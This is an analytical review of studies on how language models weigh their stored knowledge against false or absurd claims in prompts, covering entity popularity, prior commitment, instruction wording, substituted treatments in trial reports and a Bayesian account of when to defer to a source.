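Their tests of different wordings suggest a simpler explanation. With the standard question, Qwen3-14B kept the real capital in 0.0% of 2,000 sampled prompts, and Qwen3-32B did so in 2.1%. Frequency can't predict which capitals a model keeps if it keeps almost none. When the researchers replaced the question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", the rates rose to 95.0% and 95.2%, which again left little variation to predict. A fair test of these two models would need a wording that produces a more even mix of answers.

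The evidence for an effect of model size was stronger. Across the 31 models, the rank correlation between the number of parameters and how often a model kept the real capital was 0.48. The correlation was much stronger in some families than in others, at 0.82 within Pythia but only 0.14 among the post-trained Qwen3 models.

### Real entities and invented ones

A model should be least familiar with entities that don't exist. Du and colleagues used this idea to test familiarity across 122 types of question. For each type, they took 50 real entities from a knowledge graph (a database of facts that link entities) and had GPT-4 invent 50 more of the same kind. The real people included the singer Adele, and the invented ones included "Udo König". They dropped any invented name that appeared in the training text.

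Du and colleagues then compared susceptibility scores, which measure how far contexts shift a model's answers on average. In Pythia-6.9B, real entities had significantly lower scores than invented ones for 73 of the 122 types when the questions were open, and for 61 when they were yes-or-no. They suggest that the model knew little about the real entities in the remaining types. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed none.

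For real entities, the researchers counted how often each one appeared within 50 words of the correct answer in the training text. The rank correlation between this count and susceptibility was −0.23, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Higher counts mainly lowered the maximum susceptibility: scores ranged from low to high for rare pairs of entity and answer, but were all fairly low for very frequent pairs. Models were therefore rarely easily swayed on well-known facts.

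Susceptibility may be a poor measure of how models respond to false claims in particular. Each type of question came with 600 context sentences, only 6 of which mentioned any given entity. If a score averages over all 600, as the paper's description implies, it mostly reflects how much sentences about other entities affect the model's answer. A low score for Adele might then mean that irrelevant text does not distract the model, rather than that the model rejects false statements about her. In addition, a third of the sentences were negations, such as a statement that a certain city is not the capital.

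### Popularity when the prompt contains both sides

Xie and colleagues measured adoption more directly. On PopQA prompts with one passage on each side, the models kept their prior answers more often when the subject was more popular. GPT-4's memorization ratio reached 80% for the most popular questions, compared with about 65% for all questions.

Each model wrote the supporting passages itself, and may have written more detailed and convincing ones about famous subjects than about obscure ones. Some of the difference could therefore come from better evidence in the prompt rather than from a firmer hold on the fact.

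### Five newer models and the effect of committing first

Jeripity Venkata avoided this problem by using a single false sentence and no supporting passage. For his May 2026 study, he took 450 questions from PopQA and divided them into three equal groups by popularity. Subjects in the "obscure" group have at most 373 monthly views and those in the "famous" group have at least 2,893, so a subject could count as famous with fewer than 100 views a day.

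In one condition, the model saw only the false sentence and the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and asked again. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone: obscure | Sentence alone: famous | After committing: obscure | After committing: middle | After committing: famous |
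|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% |

When shown only the sentence, four of the five models adopted the false answer at least 94% of the time in every popularity group, so popularity made almost no difference for them. Only Llama resisted noticeably more when the subject was famous. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), which tested models in ten languages, also found little resistance on PopQA. The models kept their own answers in only 13.4% of conflicts on average.

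After the models had committed to an answer, the subject's popularity changed the rate at which they gave it up by 21 to 31 percentage points in four models and hardly at all in Gemini. Claude and GPT-5.5 still gave up their answers about famous subjects more than 70% of the time. DeepSeek's low rates are partly due to its many replies that matched neither answer.

Jeripity Venkata also fitted a logistic regression for each model, with the logarithm of page views as the predictor. For Claude, the coefficient was −0.391. With natural logarithms, a subject with 10,000 monthly views is ln(10,000 / 100) ≈ 4.6 units above one with 100, so the odds of adopting the false answer change by a factor of

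exp(−0.391 × 4.6) ≈ 0.17

If Claude adopted the false answer 95% of the time for the less popular subject (odds of 19 to 1), it would do so about 76% of the time for the more popular one (odds of about 3.1 to 1). A hundredfold increase in page views would therefore lower the rate by about 19 percentage points.

### The user's message may matter as much as the commitment

Jeripity Venkata concludes that an entity's popularity matters once a model has given an answer in its own turn of the conversation. A third condition, in which the user's message only reminded the model of its earlier answer, seems to support this. Claude still adopted the false answer 91% to 98% of the time, depending on the group, and GPT-5.5 did so 97% to 99% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with city latitudes also found that a model changed its answer much less often when its earlier answer was visible.

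But only the version with the model's own turn also included a warning that a new source disagreed. The reminder version gave the old answer and then the false sentence, without pointing out the conflict. The warning, rather than their earlier commitment, may have made Claude and GPT-5.5 more cautious. Including the warning in both versions could separate the two explanations.

This matters for retrieval systems, which often put a document and a question into one prompt without first asking the model for its own answer. The condition with the sentence alone is closest to such a system. In that condition, an entity's popularity did almost nothing to keep four of the five models from accepting the contradicting sentence.

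### Other explanations for the popularity gap

The study has a single, independent author, and no other group appears to have repeated it. It uses page views as a proxy for the models' confidence, which it did not measure. In the original PopQA results, page views correlated only moderately with whether models answered correctly.

The regressions also do not control for whether the model's first answer was correct. Without a document, accuracy ranged from 39.6% for DeepSeek to 62.0% for GPT-5.5, so many first answers were wrong. Some first replies may have given no answer. For example, a model that said it didn't know who directed an obscure film would have no answer to keep when a document named a director. Models probably give more of these replies, and more wrong answers, for obscure subjects. This could create a popularity gap even if models kept their correct answers equally often for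 well-known and obscure subjects.

Whether its first answer was correct made a large difference for Llama. In the reminder condition, it adopted the false answer 83.0% of the time when its first answer had been wrong and 56.6% of the time when it had been right. This 26-point gap is nearly as large as its 29-point popularity gap in the same condition. The other four models showed no significant difference, but three of them adopted almost every false answer in that condition anyway. The paper does not report this comparison for the condition in which the models had committed to an answer in their own turn, where the popularity gap was clearest.

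The type of fact and the popularity of the false answer could also contribute. Yu and colleagues found that the false answer's popularity made a difference for capitals, but Jeripity Venkata did not control for it. His sample also contains many questions about directors, screenwriters and genres, so his results may not extend to medicine or geography.

The paper's discussion wrongly states that GPT-5.5 adopted 94.6% of false answers even for famous subjects, and uses this figure to argue that the model is vulnerable to misinformation. In the paper's table, 94.6% is the rate for obscure subjects, and the rate for famous ones is 71.0%. The vulnerability is still considerable, but the discussion overstates the rate for famous subjects by almost 24 percentage points.

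The study also compared popularity with the number of times editors had revised a subject's Wikidata entry. Popularity predicted resistance but the number of edits did not, although edits had been a consistent predictor in DynamicQA. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to PopQA's questions, which mostly ask about facts that do not change. His edit counts also cover every revision of an entry, not just those to the fact in question. The popularity coefficient in this analysis is −0.918, about twice as large as for any model separately, so its size should be interpreted with caution. A switch from natural to base-10 logarithms would explain the increase, since it multiplies such coefficients by 2.3.

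### Measuring how firmly a model has stored a fact

Page views give every fact about a person the same score. To measure memorization strength for individual facts, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, used each model's own answers. They asked every question in seven different wordings, without supplying a document, and grouped the answers that agreed. Their score is the entropy of these groups, as in semantic entropy, but with the sign reversed. It is 0 when all seven answers agree and about −0.41 when one differs. The strongest category ran from −0.25 to 0, so it contained only questions that a model answered the same way all seven times.

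Li and colleagues then gave six models a sentence supporting a different answer and let them choose between their original answer, the new one and "uncertain". All six kept their original answers more often when memorization was stronger. In DynamicQA, by contrast, semantic entropy barely predicted resistance. Li and colleagues computed their score from counts of answers, which avoids the scaling problem in DynamicQA's measure. They also varied the wording of the question, which may reveal weak memorization that repeated sampling of one wording would miss.

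The models also resisted more on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries about mostly well-known subjects, than on PopQA:

| Model | Kept its answer: PopQA | Kept its answer: Natural Questions | Chose "uncertain": PopQA | Chose "uncertain": Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13.3% | 50.0% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.7% | 26.4% | 7.2% | 13.7% |
| ChatGPT | 3.3% | 19.5% | 1.9% | 5.4% |
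| Llama 2 7B | 0.4% | 7.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.1% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 41.6% |

This comparison fits the idea that models hold on to familiar facts, but the two sets also differ in question type and in how the researchers created the false answers. A model can also resist a false answer without keeping its own. Claude 3.5 rarely kept its own answer, but it chose "uncertain" for 41.6% of the Natural Questions, especially often when its memorization was strong.

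Memorization strength helps predict which answers a given model will keep, but not which models keep their answers most often. Llama 3.2 3B had the weakest memorization of the six models, yet it kept its answers more often than any except GPT-4. Models can also give up strongly memorized answers. When Li and colleagues added two paraphrases of the contradicting sentence, the share of Natural Questions on which GPT-4 kept its answer fell from 50.0% to 11.3%.

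Li and colleagues did not compare popular and obscure subjects that models had memorized equally well. Such a comparison would show whether popularity has its own effect or matters only because models memorize facts about popular subjects better.

### Does repetition in training cause resistance?

Studies of existing models can't show that seeing a subject often in training makes a model resist contradicting context, because famous subjects differ from obscure ones in many other ways. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* by training small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university and a field of study. Most training documents contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in random order. When a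 fact appeared a second time, a model could predict it either from memory or by copying it from the earlier paragraph.

The researchers tested the trained models by putting a biography with false details in the prompt. At first, all the people appeared equally often in training and the two paragraphs always agreed. The model learned the facts almost perfectly, giving the right answer an average probability of 0.998 with no document in the prompt. Despite this near-certainty, it consistently followed the false biography.

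Kim and colleagues then introduced errors into 1% of the details in the first paragraphs and left the second ones correct. Copying now sometimes led to the wrong prediction, so recalling a well-memorized fact became more reliable than copying. As training continued, the model increasingly favored its memorized answers over the false biography. But it also got worse at reading biographies of people it had never encountered, and by the end of training it answered only 31.5% of questions about them correctly.

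Making some people much more common than others largely solved this problem. The researchers made each person's frequency proportional to 1/rank, so the most common person appeared twice as often as the second and 50,000 times as often as the last. By this formula, the top 5% of people account for about 74% of appearances and the bottom 5% for less than 0.5%. Accuracy on new people rose to 84.0%. The model now resisted false biographies of the most common 5% but still followed those of the rarest 5%, sometimes even when it could recall the right answer on its own.

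When the frequencies were unequal but the paragraphs always agreed, the model mostly followed the false biography at every level of confidence. With a 1% error rate, it resisted more as its confidence rose, which is the pattern Wu and colleagues reported in ClashEval. This suggests that confidence predicts resistance in ordinary language models partly because their training text contains contradictions.

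The experiment is the best evidence that frequency can cause resistance, because the researchers decided how often each invented person appeared. But it cannot separate the effect of a person's popularity from the effect of repeating a fact, because each paragraph gave all four details, so a person's university appeared as often as the person did. In real text, a celebrity's name may appear far more often than information about where they went to university.

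Later training can change these tendencies. Kim and colleagues gave two models contexts with false capitals, before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests. Pythia-6.9B kept the real capital 86.8% of the time before tuning and 18.3% afterward, while OLMo-7B fell from 55.1% to 21.4%. The effect varies in direction between models. Fouilhé and colleagues found that instruction-tuned Ministral models kept the real capital 41 percentage points more often than the versions without this training, while Qwen3 models with further training kept it 10 points less often. A popularity effect found in a model before instruction tuning may therefore be much weaker or stronger in the chatbot that people use.

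## When do models follow a document even if its claims are absurd?

Models often follow absurd documents when the prompt asks them to interpret or restate a text. In one experiment, nine models drew much the same conclusions from clinical trials after researchers replaced the treatment with a household object or a poison. When the prompt asks for the model's own knowledge, models are less likely to accept absurd claims or claims about famous subjects. One explanation is that prior confidence and the size of the error matter less when a model reports what a text says than when it answers a question about the world. Much of the evidence fits this explanation, but contradictions also interfere with tasks that only require the model to report the text.

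### Trial reports with poisons in place of drugs

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* introduced MedCounterFact, a test based on 203 questions about real clinical trials. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with an alternative, such as a placebo, and models can also answer "uncertain". The prompt includes reports of the relevant trials, usually one to three. The expected answers come from expert reviews of the same trials.

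The researchers replaced the treatment throughout the question and the reports with one of four kinds of substitute:

- a nonsense word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment, usually for a different condition, such as penicillin
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

Nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, mostly gave the same answers when the treatments in trial reports were replaced with nonsense words such as "blirbex" or with objects such as bowling balls. The kind of substitute made little difference, and the models did not answer "uncertain" much more often about bowling balls than about blirbex, even though blirbex could be the name of a new drug. When the prompt left out the trial reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the substitutes than for the real treatments. They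 could therefore sometimes tell that something was wrong, but they followed the reports anyway.

A skeptical prompt helped only a little. It told the models to question the plausibility of the claims and to lean toward "uncertain" if the evidence seemed implausible. With this prompt, replacing the real treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. Llama 3.1 405B reacted about as little as the 8B version, and a model with extra medical training was no more sensitive than the others.

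The models' written reasoning shows how they handled the substituted terms. One response suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. Another included a plan to subtract the result of a trial's standard arm from that of its "ladder arm". A third objected that cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment, but such objections almost disappeared when the prompt included trial reports. With those reports, up to 80% of responses about poisons showed no sign that the model had noticed a problem.

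The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish how one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, internally represents everyday objects from how it represents medical treatments. They then applied it to each mention of "toaster" in an altered report. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labeled the toaster as a treatment. Scattering the word through random sentences from trial reports did not have this effect, so medical vocabulary alone can't explain it. The test covered one word in one model, but it suggests that the model's representation of "toaster" took on a new meaning over the course of the report.

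### The models had no competing answer to give up

MedCounterFact differs from the usual conflict experiment because the researchers changed the question as well as the reports. A model may have a stored answer for the Olympic 100-meter record, but it has none for how bowling balls compare with a placebo in a trial, so the reports contradict only its general knowledge about bowling balls. The test therefore isolates implausibility from the other meanings of deviation. It cannot show whether a model that was confident of a different answer would have kept it.

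A model may also treat the substitute as a label for the real treatment. Llama 3.1 8B summarized one altered report as comparing the standard procedure with a "ladder", which it described as starting HIV medication on the day of the test. After a year, 80% of the ladder group had started medication, compared with 72% of the other group. The answer "higher" is therefore correct for that trial, whatever the report calls the treatment. A careful human reader would give the same answer but also point out that "ladder" makes no sense.

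Agreement with the original answers can also overstate how often models accepted an absurd effect. The expected answer to 46.3% of the questions is "no difference", and a model could reasonably guess that when comparing a bowling ball with a placebo. The lack of both objections and "uncertain" answers is better evidence that absurdity does not reliably make models resist a document.

### False data made little difference in a writing task

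Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested nine open-weight models on a task that requires no judgment about truth. The models had to turn short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak people, places and events into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a minority language with about 25,000 speakers.

For 912 of these lists, the researchers also made a false version, by swapping in random names, dates or places of the same type, and a fictional version with invented ones. Another language model, Kimi K3, rated how faithful each output was to its list on a scale from 1 to 5:

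| Size of the writing model | True data | Fictional data | False data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

False data lowered the average score by 0.049 points. One output in 82 falling from 5 to 1 would have the same effect (4/82 ≈ 0.049). Language had a much larger effect, with average scores 1.41 points lower in Upper Sorbian than in English.

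The size of the effect depends on the automated judge. When DeepSeek V4 Pro rated the same outputs, false data cost 0.177 points, more than three times as much. Kimi is probably the better judge, because its ratings agreed much more closely with those of human annotators. On a fresh sample of 108 outputs, its weighted kappa was 0.711, compared with 0.350 for DeepSeek. (A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.)

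Even Kimi's ratings exceeded the human ones by 0.35 points for true data but only 0.16 for false data. This difference of 0.19 is almost four times the penalty that Kimi found, so Kimi's bias alone could have produced the penalty. We cannot subtract the difference from the penalty, though, because the sample the annotators rated was deliberately chosen to include many difficult outputs.

The effect may also be weak because the models did not know the facts. When Kochelka and colleagues asked them to classify the lists as true, false or fictional, the best model was right 54.2% of the time and the small ones scored close to the 33% expected by chance.

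To allow for this, the researchers compared the scores by how each model had classified the data. Large models scored about the same on data they had classified as true (4.94) and as false (4.92). Medium models scored slightly higher on data they had classified as false (4.80 against 4.72). Only the small models scored clearly lower on data they had classified as false (3.44 against 3.88), and their classifications were barely better than guesses.

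Llama 4 Scout did not always follow the document. When one list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, it wrote 1620, the correct year. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because this was before his birth. In both cases, the model had enough knowledge to detect that the date was impossible, so the replies fit the idea that high prior confidence and large errors make models resist the context. The replies still counted as errors because the instructions required the model to preserve every value exactly.

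### The task decides which answer is correct

In a history quiz, 1620 would have been the correct answer. Similarly, a model should keep a forged letter's date when translating the letter, but should not rely on that date when answering a question about the event. We therefore can't judge how well a model performs from its context preference rate unless we know what the prompt asked it to do.

The difference between answering a question about the world and reporting what a text says could explain why models accepted larger errors less often in ClashEval, while absurdity hardly mattered in MedCounterFact. Implausibility and prior confidence are reasons to doubt a document when a model answers a question about the world, but they are irrelevant when it only reports the text. The writing task is clearly reporting, and MedCounterFact is also closer to reporting because its prompts ask for an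 answer based on the supplied trials.

If this explanation is right, changing only the instruction should change how much confidence and deviation matter. Jeripity Venkata tested the effect of the instruction on 100 PopQA questions, each paired with one false sentence. One prompt told the models to answer only from the document, while the other told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer.

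| Model | Document only | Own knowledge | Own knowledge: obscure subjects | Own knowledge: famous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6.1% | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 7.6% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 50.6% | 55.9% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 70.8% | 76.5% | 39.4% |

In the three commercial models, the instruction mattered much more than popularity and almost stopped them from adopting false answers. Llama and DeepSeek followed the instruction less reliably.

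The overall rates are higher than the average of the popularity groups, probably because they leave out replies that matched neither answer. For DeepSeek, the groups add up to 63 false answers in 100 replies. If 11 replies matched neither answer, the overall rate would be

63 / (100 − 11) = 70.8%

which is the published figure. The same calculation works for the other four models. It implies that Gemini adopted the false answer 6 times, kept its own 45 times and gave neither 49 times. Telling a model to use its own knowledge may therefore stop it from copying a false claim without making it return to its original answer.

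Popularity mattered when the prompt asked for the models' own knowledge, as it had after models committed to an answer earlier in the conversation. But each group had only 33 or 34 questions, and the difference between obscure and famous subjects was three or four questions for each commercial model. The evidence comes mainly from Llama, which adopted 19 false answers about obscure subjects and 9 about famous ones, and DeepSeek, which adopted 26 and 13. The test did not vary how absurd the claims were.

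### A looser prompt made confidence matter more

ClashEval provides a more direct test, because Wu and colleagues measured confidence by token probability. They gave GPT-4 three versions of the instruction:

- The *strict* prompt told it to adhere absolutely to the context and not to rely on previous knowledge.
- The *standard* prompt told it to use the retrieved context.
- The *loose* prompt told it to consider the context but "use your reasonable judgment based on what you know" about the subject.

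With the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the context less often than with the strict one, and the rate fell more steeply as the model's prior confidence rose, as the explanation predicts. Wu and colleagues show this in a chart but don't give the slopes, and they did not repeat the comparison for the size of the error.

A ceiling effect could also explain the difference in slopes. Suppose that high confidence lowers the log-odds of following the document by 2, whatever the prompt. These invented starting rates show what would happen:

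| Prompt | Follows the document at low confidence | At high confidence | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99% | 93% | 6 |
| Loose | 70% | 24% | 46 |

Confidence has the same effect on the log-odds in both rows, but the rate falls less with the strict prompt because it starts close to 100%. Jeripity Venkata's document-only results can't show whether confidence matters, because the models followed the document every time.

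Which explanation is right matters for designing a retrieval system. If the model ignores truth whenever it reports a text, its prior confidence will stay irrelevant as long as the task is the same. But if the strict prompt only pushes the rate of following the document close to 100%, slightly weaker wording could make confidence matter again.

### Absurd and plausible contradictions across different tasks

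*Task Matters* is the most useful test because it varies both the task and the plausibility of the document. The researchers first identified which answer each of six models consistently endorsed when asked in several ways. They then gave each model a passage that agreed with its answer, one that supported a plausible alternative, or one that GPT-4o had rewritten to make an implausible claim.

One question is about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model's initial answer is that a boulder made them, a plausible alternative is that Mars's gravity did. The implausible passage attributes them to a witch's dance party among tiny aliens.

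Each passage appeared in several tasks. In the simplest, the model had to copy the sentence that answered the question. In two others, it had to choose from four answers, relying either on the passage alone or on its own knowledge alone. The table gives results for two small models:

| Model and task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B: copy a sentence | 76.7 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
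| Mistral-7B: use only the passage | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 |
| Mistral-7B: use only own knowledge | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: copy a sentence | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: use only the passage | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: use only own knowledge | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |

The copying scores measure overlap with the correct sentence, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. In the own-knowledge task, "correct" means the answer the model originally endorsed, which may not be the only defensible one.

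When the task required them to consult their own knowledge, both models kept their original answers more often if the contradiction was implausible than if it was plausible, which fits the explanation well. The effect was larger in GPT-5.2, which gave its original answer 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one.

GPT-5.2's drop to 33.7% also shows that an instruction to ignore a passage can fail badly. But a similar instruction almost eliminated false answers from GPT-5.5 in Jeripity Venkata's test. The questions may explain the difference. The plausible passages in *Task Matters* came from datasets of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so these passages could have given GPT-5.2 a good reason to reconsider.

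An appendix to *Task Matters* repeats the test on questions that models always answered correctly when given an agreeing passage. The columns in its table appear to be running averages, since one row is 100, 50, 33.3 and 25. The listed figures for Mistral-7B are 63.5% for plausible contradictions and 45.3% for implausible ones, the reverse of the own-knowledge result. Undoing the averaging gives about 27% and 50%, which agrees with the main results.

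The copying task fits too, because contradictions barely lowered the scores and absurd ones often raised them. The researchers suggest that an absurd sentence may be easier to pick out.

### Models struggled to report passages they disagreed with

The passage-only task is an exception. GPT-5.2's accuracy on it was about 31 percentage points lower with implausible contradictions than with agreeing passages, even though the prompt told the models to answer strictly from the passage. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B also lost accuracy (see table).

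Absurdity had no consistent effect on scores in this task. Mistral-7B did better with implausible contradictions than with plausible ones, while Qwen2.5-7B did worse. OLMo2-13B scored 16.0% with plausible contradictions and 4.8% with implausible ones, but it scored only 25.9% even when the passage agreed with it.

A follow-up test also casts some doubt on the gap. The researchers tried weaker and stronger wordings of the instructions on Mistral-7B and reported that the relative patterns held. But with the neutral wording of the passage-only instruction, the model scored 44.8% when the passage matched its prior knowledge and about 58% for both kinds of contradiction, which reverses the main result. The own-knowledge pattern held, so the evidence that models resist absurd claims when they use their own knowledge is stronger than the evidence that they resist contradictions when they report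 a passage.

An example from the same paper suggests that a model's own views can still affect how it performs a text-based task. GPT-4o graded an answer to the question of whether people can treat a toothache at home. The reference answer was "Yes". The graded answer said that they usually could, and repeated a passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its task was to compare the answer with the reference.

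### When the user and the document both make claims

In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on questions about everyday knowledge and school mathematics. Before each question, the prompt could include a right or wrong claim from a user, a document or both.

In 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, a correct claim raised the odds of a correct answer more when it came from a document than when it came from a user. Models also accepted wrong claims more readily from documents than from users. In one comparison, they kept a correct answer 41% of the time when a user contradicted it and 31% of the time when a document did.

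When the user and the document disagreed, their effects largely canceled out and the model's confidence in the correct answer hardly changed. Wrong claims with no correct claim beside them had a dramatic effect. On the everyday questions, they lowered the log probability of the correct answer by an average of 7.3 bits, which means dividing the probability by

2^7.3 ≈ 158

The claims were also more persuasive when they referred to details of the question. When the claims simply stated an answer, the odds of a correct answer to an everyday question, across the 27 models, were 25.7 times as high if the model had been right without any claims. That figure fell to 13.7 when the claims were tailored to the question.

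Models varied greatly in how much they relied on the document and how much on their own knowledge, which suggests that the task alone does not determine the balance. These questions were about the world or had a calculable answer, and the standard prompt did not ask models to report what a source said. If only the task mattered, we would expect most models to keep their correct answers, at least in arithmetic. On the mathematics questions, a correct claim in the document multiplied Llama 3 8B's odds of answering correctly by about 50, while having been right without the document multiplied them by only 8. For GPT-4o, a correct claim multiplied the odds by 2.6, and having been right without the document multiplied them by 11.2.

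Li and colleagues also varied the instruction given to Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. With a neutral instruction, the model kept 45.3% of its correct answers after reading a wrong claim. It kept 56.5% when told to use only its own knowledge and 33.2% when told to use only the user's claim. These differences fit the explanation, but the model still gave up 43.5% of its correct answers when told to rely only on its own knowledge.

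The model also still accepted correct claims when instructed to use its own knowledge. If it had stopped using outside information, it should have accepted fewer of them. The instruction seems to have made it more discerning or more cautious about wrong claims, rather than making it rely only on its own knowledge. The experiment did not vary how absurd the claims were, so it cannot show whether the instruction made implausibility matter more.

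### Where the explanation falls short

Results from prompts with no instruction about sources are the hardest to reconcile. When Jeripity Venkata showed five models only a false sentence and a question about the world, four almost always adopted the false answer, however famous the subject. The models may have treated the prompt as a reading exercise, since such exercises also place a question after a text. But we would be inferring this from the same answers we are trying to explain.

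Researchers could test this by asking a model, after it has answered, whether the document's claim is true. A model that gave the false answer but recognized the claim as false would have been reporting the text, while one that also endorsed the claim would have changed its answer about the world. Researchers should ask each wording of the follow-up question in a separate copy of the conversation, since asking about truth might itself prompt the model to reconsider.

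Whether a model follows a false statement can depend on text that seems unrelated to the task. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted text about plant cells between a false statement about a capital and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, about 128 tokens of this text raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. Similar text lowered the share by up to 28 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and 39 in the Ministral family. The question, the false capital and the model's prior knowledge were the same with and without the added text. A relationship between confidence and resistance measured with one prompt layout may therefore not hold with another, even for the same task.

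## When should a model give way, and can its confidence help it decide?

A model should give way when the document's answer is more likely to be true than its own. Whether it is depends on the probability the model gave the document's answer beforehand, how often the source is wrong, and which errors the source tends to make. Prior confidence relates only to the first. Methods that use it have improved accuracy in tests with many false documents, but they also lead models to keep more of their own mistakes, so they could lower accuracy where most documents are right.

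### A benchmark from Bayes' rule

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, not a description of how language models work. Suppose a source is right with probability r and, when wrong, gives a particular wrong value v with probability e. Before reading the document, the model assigned v probability p.

A document can state v for two reasons. Either v is true and the source reports it correctly, which has probability rp, or v is false and the source has made this particular error, which has probability (1 − r)e(1 − p). Bayes' rule divides the probability of the true report by the total:

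P(v is true) = rp / [rp + (1 − r)e(1 − p)]

Let r = 0.9 and e = 0.01, so a source that errs picks evenly among 100 wrong values. Suppose also that the model divides the probability it doesn't give to its own answer evenly among 20 neighboring values. Each neighbor gets 0.5/20 = 0.025 if the model gives its own answer 0.5, and 0.0025 if it gives its own answer 0.95. A remote value gets 0.00001, which is too little to affect the other figures.

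| Document's value | Confidence in own answer | p | e | Probability that the document is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 96% |
| Nearby | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 69% |
| Nearby | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 31% |
| Remote | either | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 1% |

The calculation for the second row is

0.9 × 0.0025 / (0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.9975) ≈ 0.69

Confidence and deviation thus appear as two features of one prior distribution, and both affect the result only through p. Higher confidence in one answer leaves less probability for all the others, and values far from that answer already have little.

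This suggests what a joint analysis of confidence and distance, which ClashEval lacks, might show. If the leftover probability always has the same shape around the model's answer, confidence and distance contribute additively to the log-odds, with no interaction. An interaction would mean that the shape changes with confidence, or that the model does not combine the evidence in this way.

The third row shows why closeness alone does not justify acceptance. Sources often contain small errors, such as outdated figures and slips in a final digit. If errors cluster near the truth, so that e is 0.05 for a nearby value, the probability that the document is right falls from 69% to 31%, and the model's own answer becomes the better choice, with a 66% probability of being right. The source would have to be right more than 95% of the time to bring the document's probability back above 50%.

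The same reasoning applies to remote values. Doses that are wrong by exactly a factor of ten are fairly common because decimal points get misplaced, so a tenfold dose is suspect both because p is low and because e is high. But if the source almost never made a certain kind of error (e = 0.0001), even the remote value in the table would have a 47% chance of being true.

### Models give their own knowledge too little weight

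When a question has only two possible answers, e = 1, and the formula reduces to the rule from the city-latitude experiment: switch if r exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to apply this rule. They used artificial clues to set how strongly the model should favor its first answer. A source then asserted the opposite and stated its own reliability.

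The untrained model made the right choice 64% of the time, or 72% when the prompt explained how to treat such sources. Training on pairs of better and worse replies raised this to 84%, while training the model to imitate the better replies alone gave only 50%. The trained model accepted a source only when its reliability was about 0.1 higher than the rule requires. It also used the source's self-reported reliability, even when a separate audit contradicted it. This limits the method's use in retrieval, because few web pages state their error rate and a dishonest one could invent it.

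If a question has four options and a source's errors are spread evenly among the wrong ones, a model should multiply its odds on the source's answer by 3r/(1 − r), where r is the source's accuracy. A source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance and should change nothing, while one that is right half the time should triple the odds. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) varied a source's stated accuracy from 0% to 100% and found that the responses of a Qwen and a Gemma model did not match this benchmark. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that models gained confidence from true evidence as Bayesian principles require, but departed from those principles with other kinds of evidence.

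Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured one such departure. They gave nine models arithmetic problems, each with a proposed answer, and estimated how much weight each model kept on its original preferences. The weight would be 1 for a rational reasoner, but it ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 across the models.

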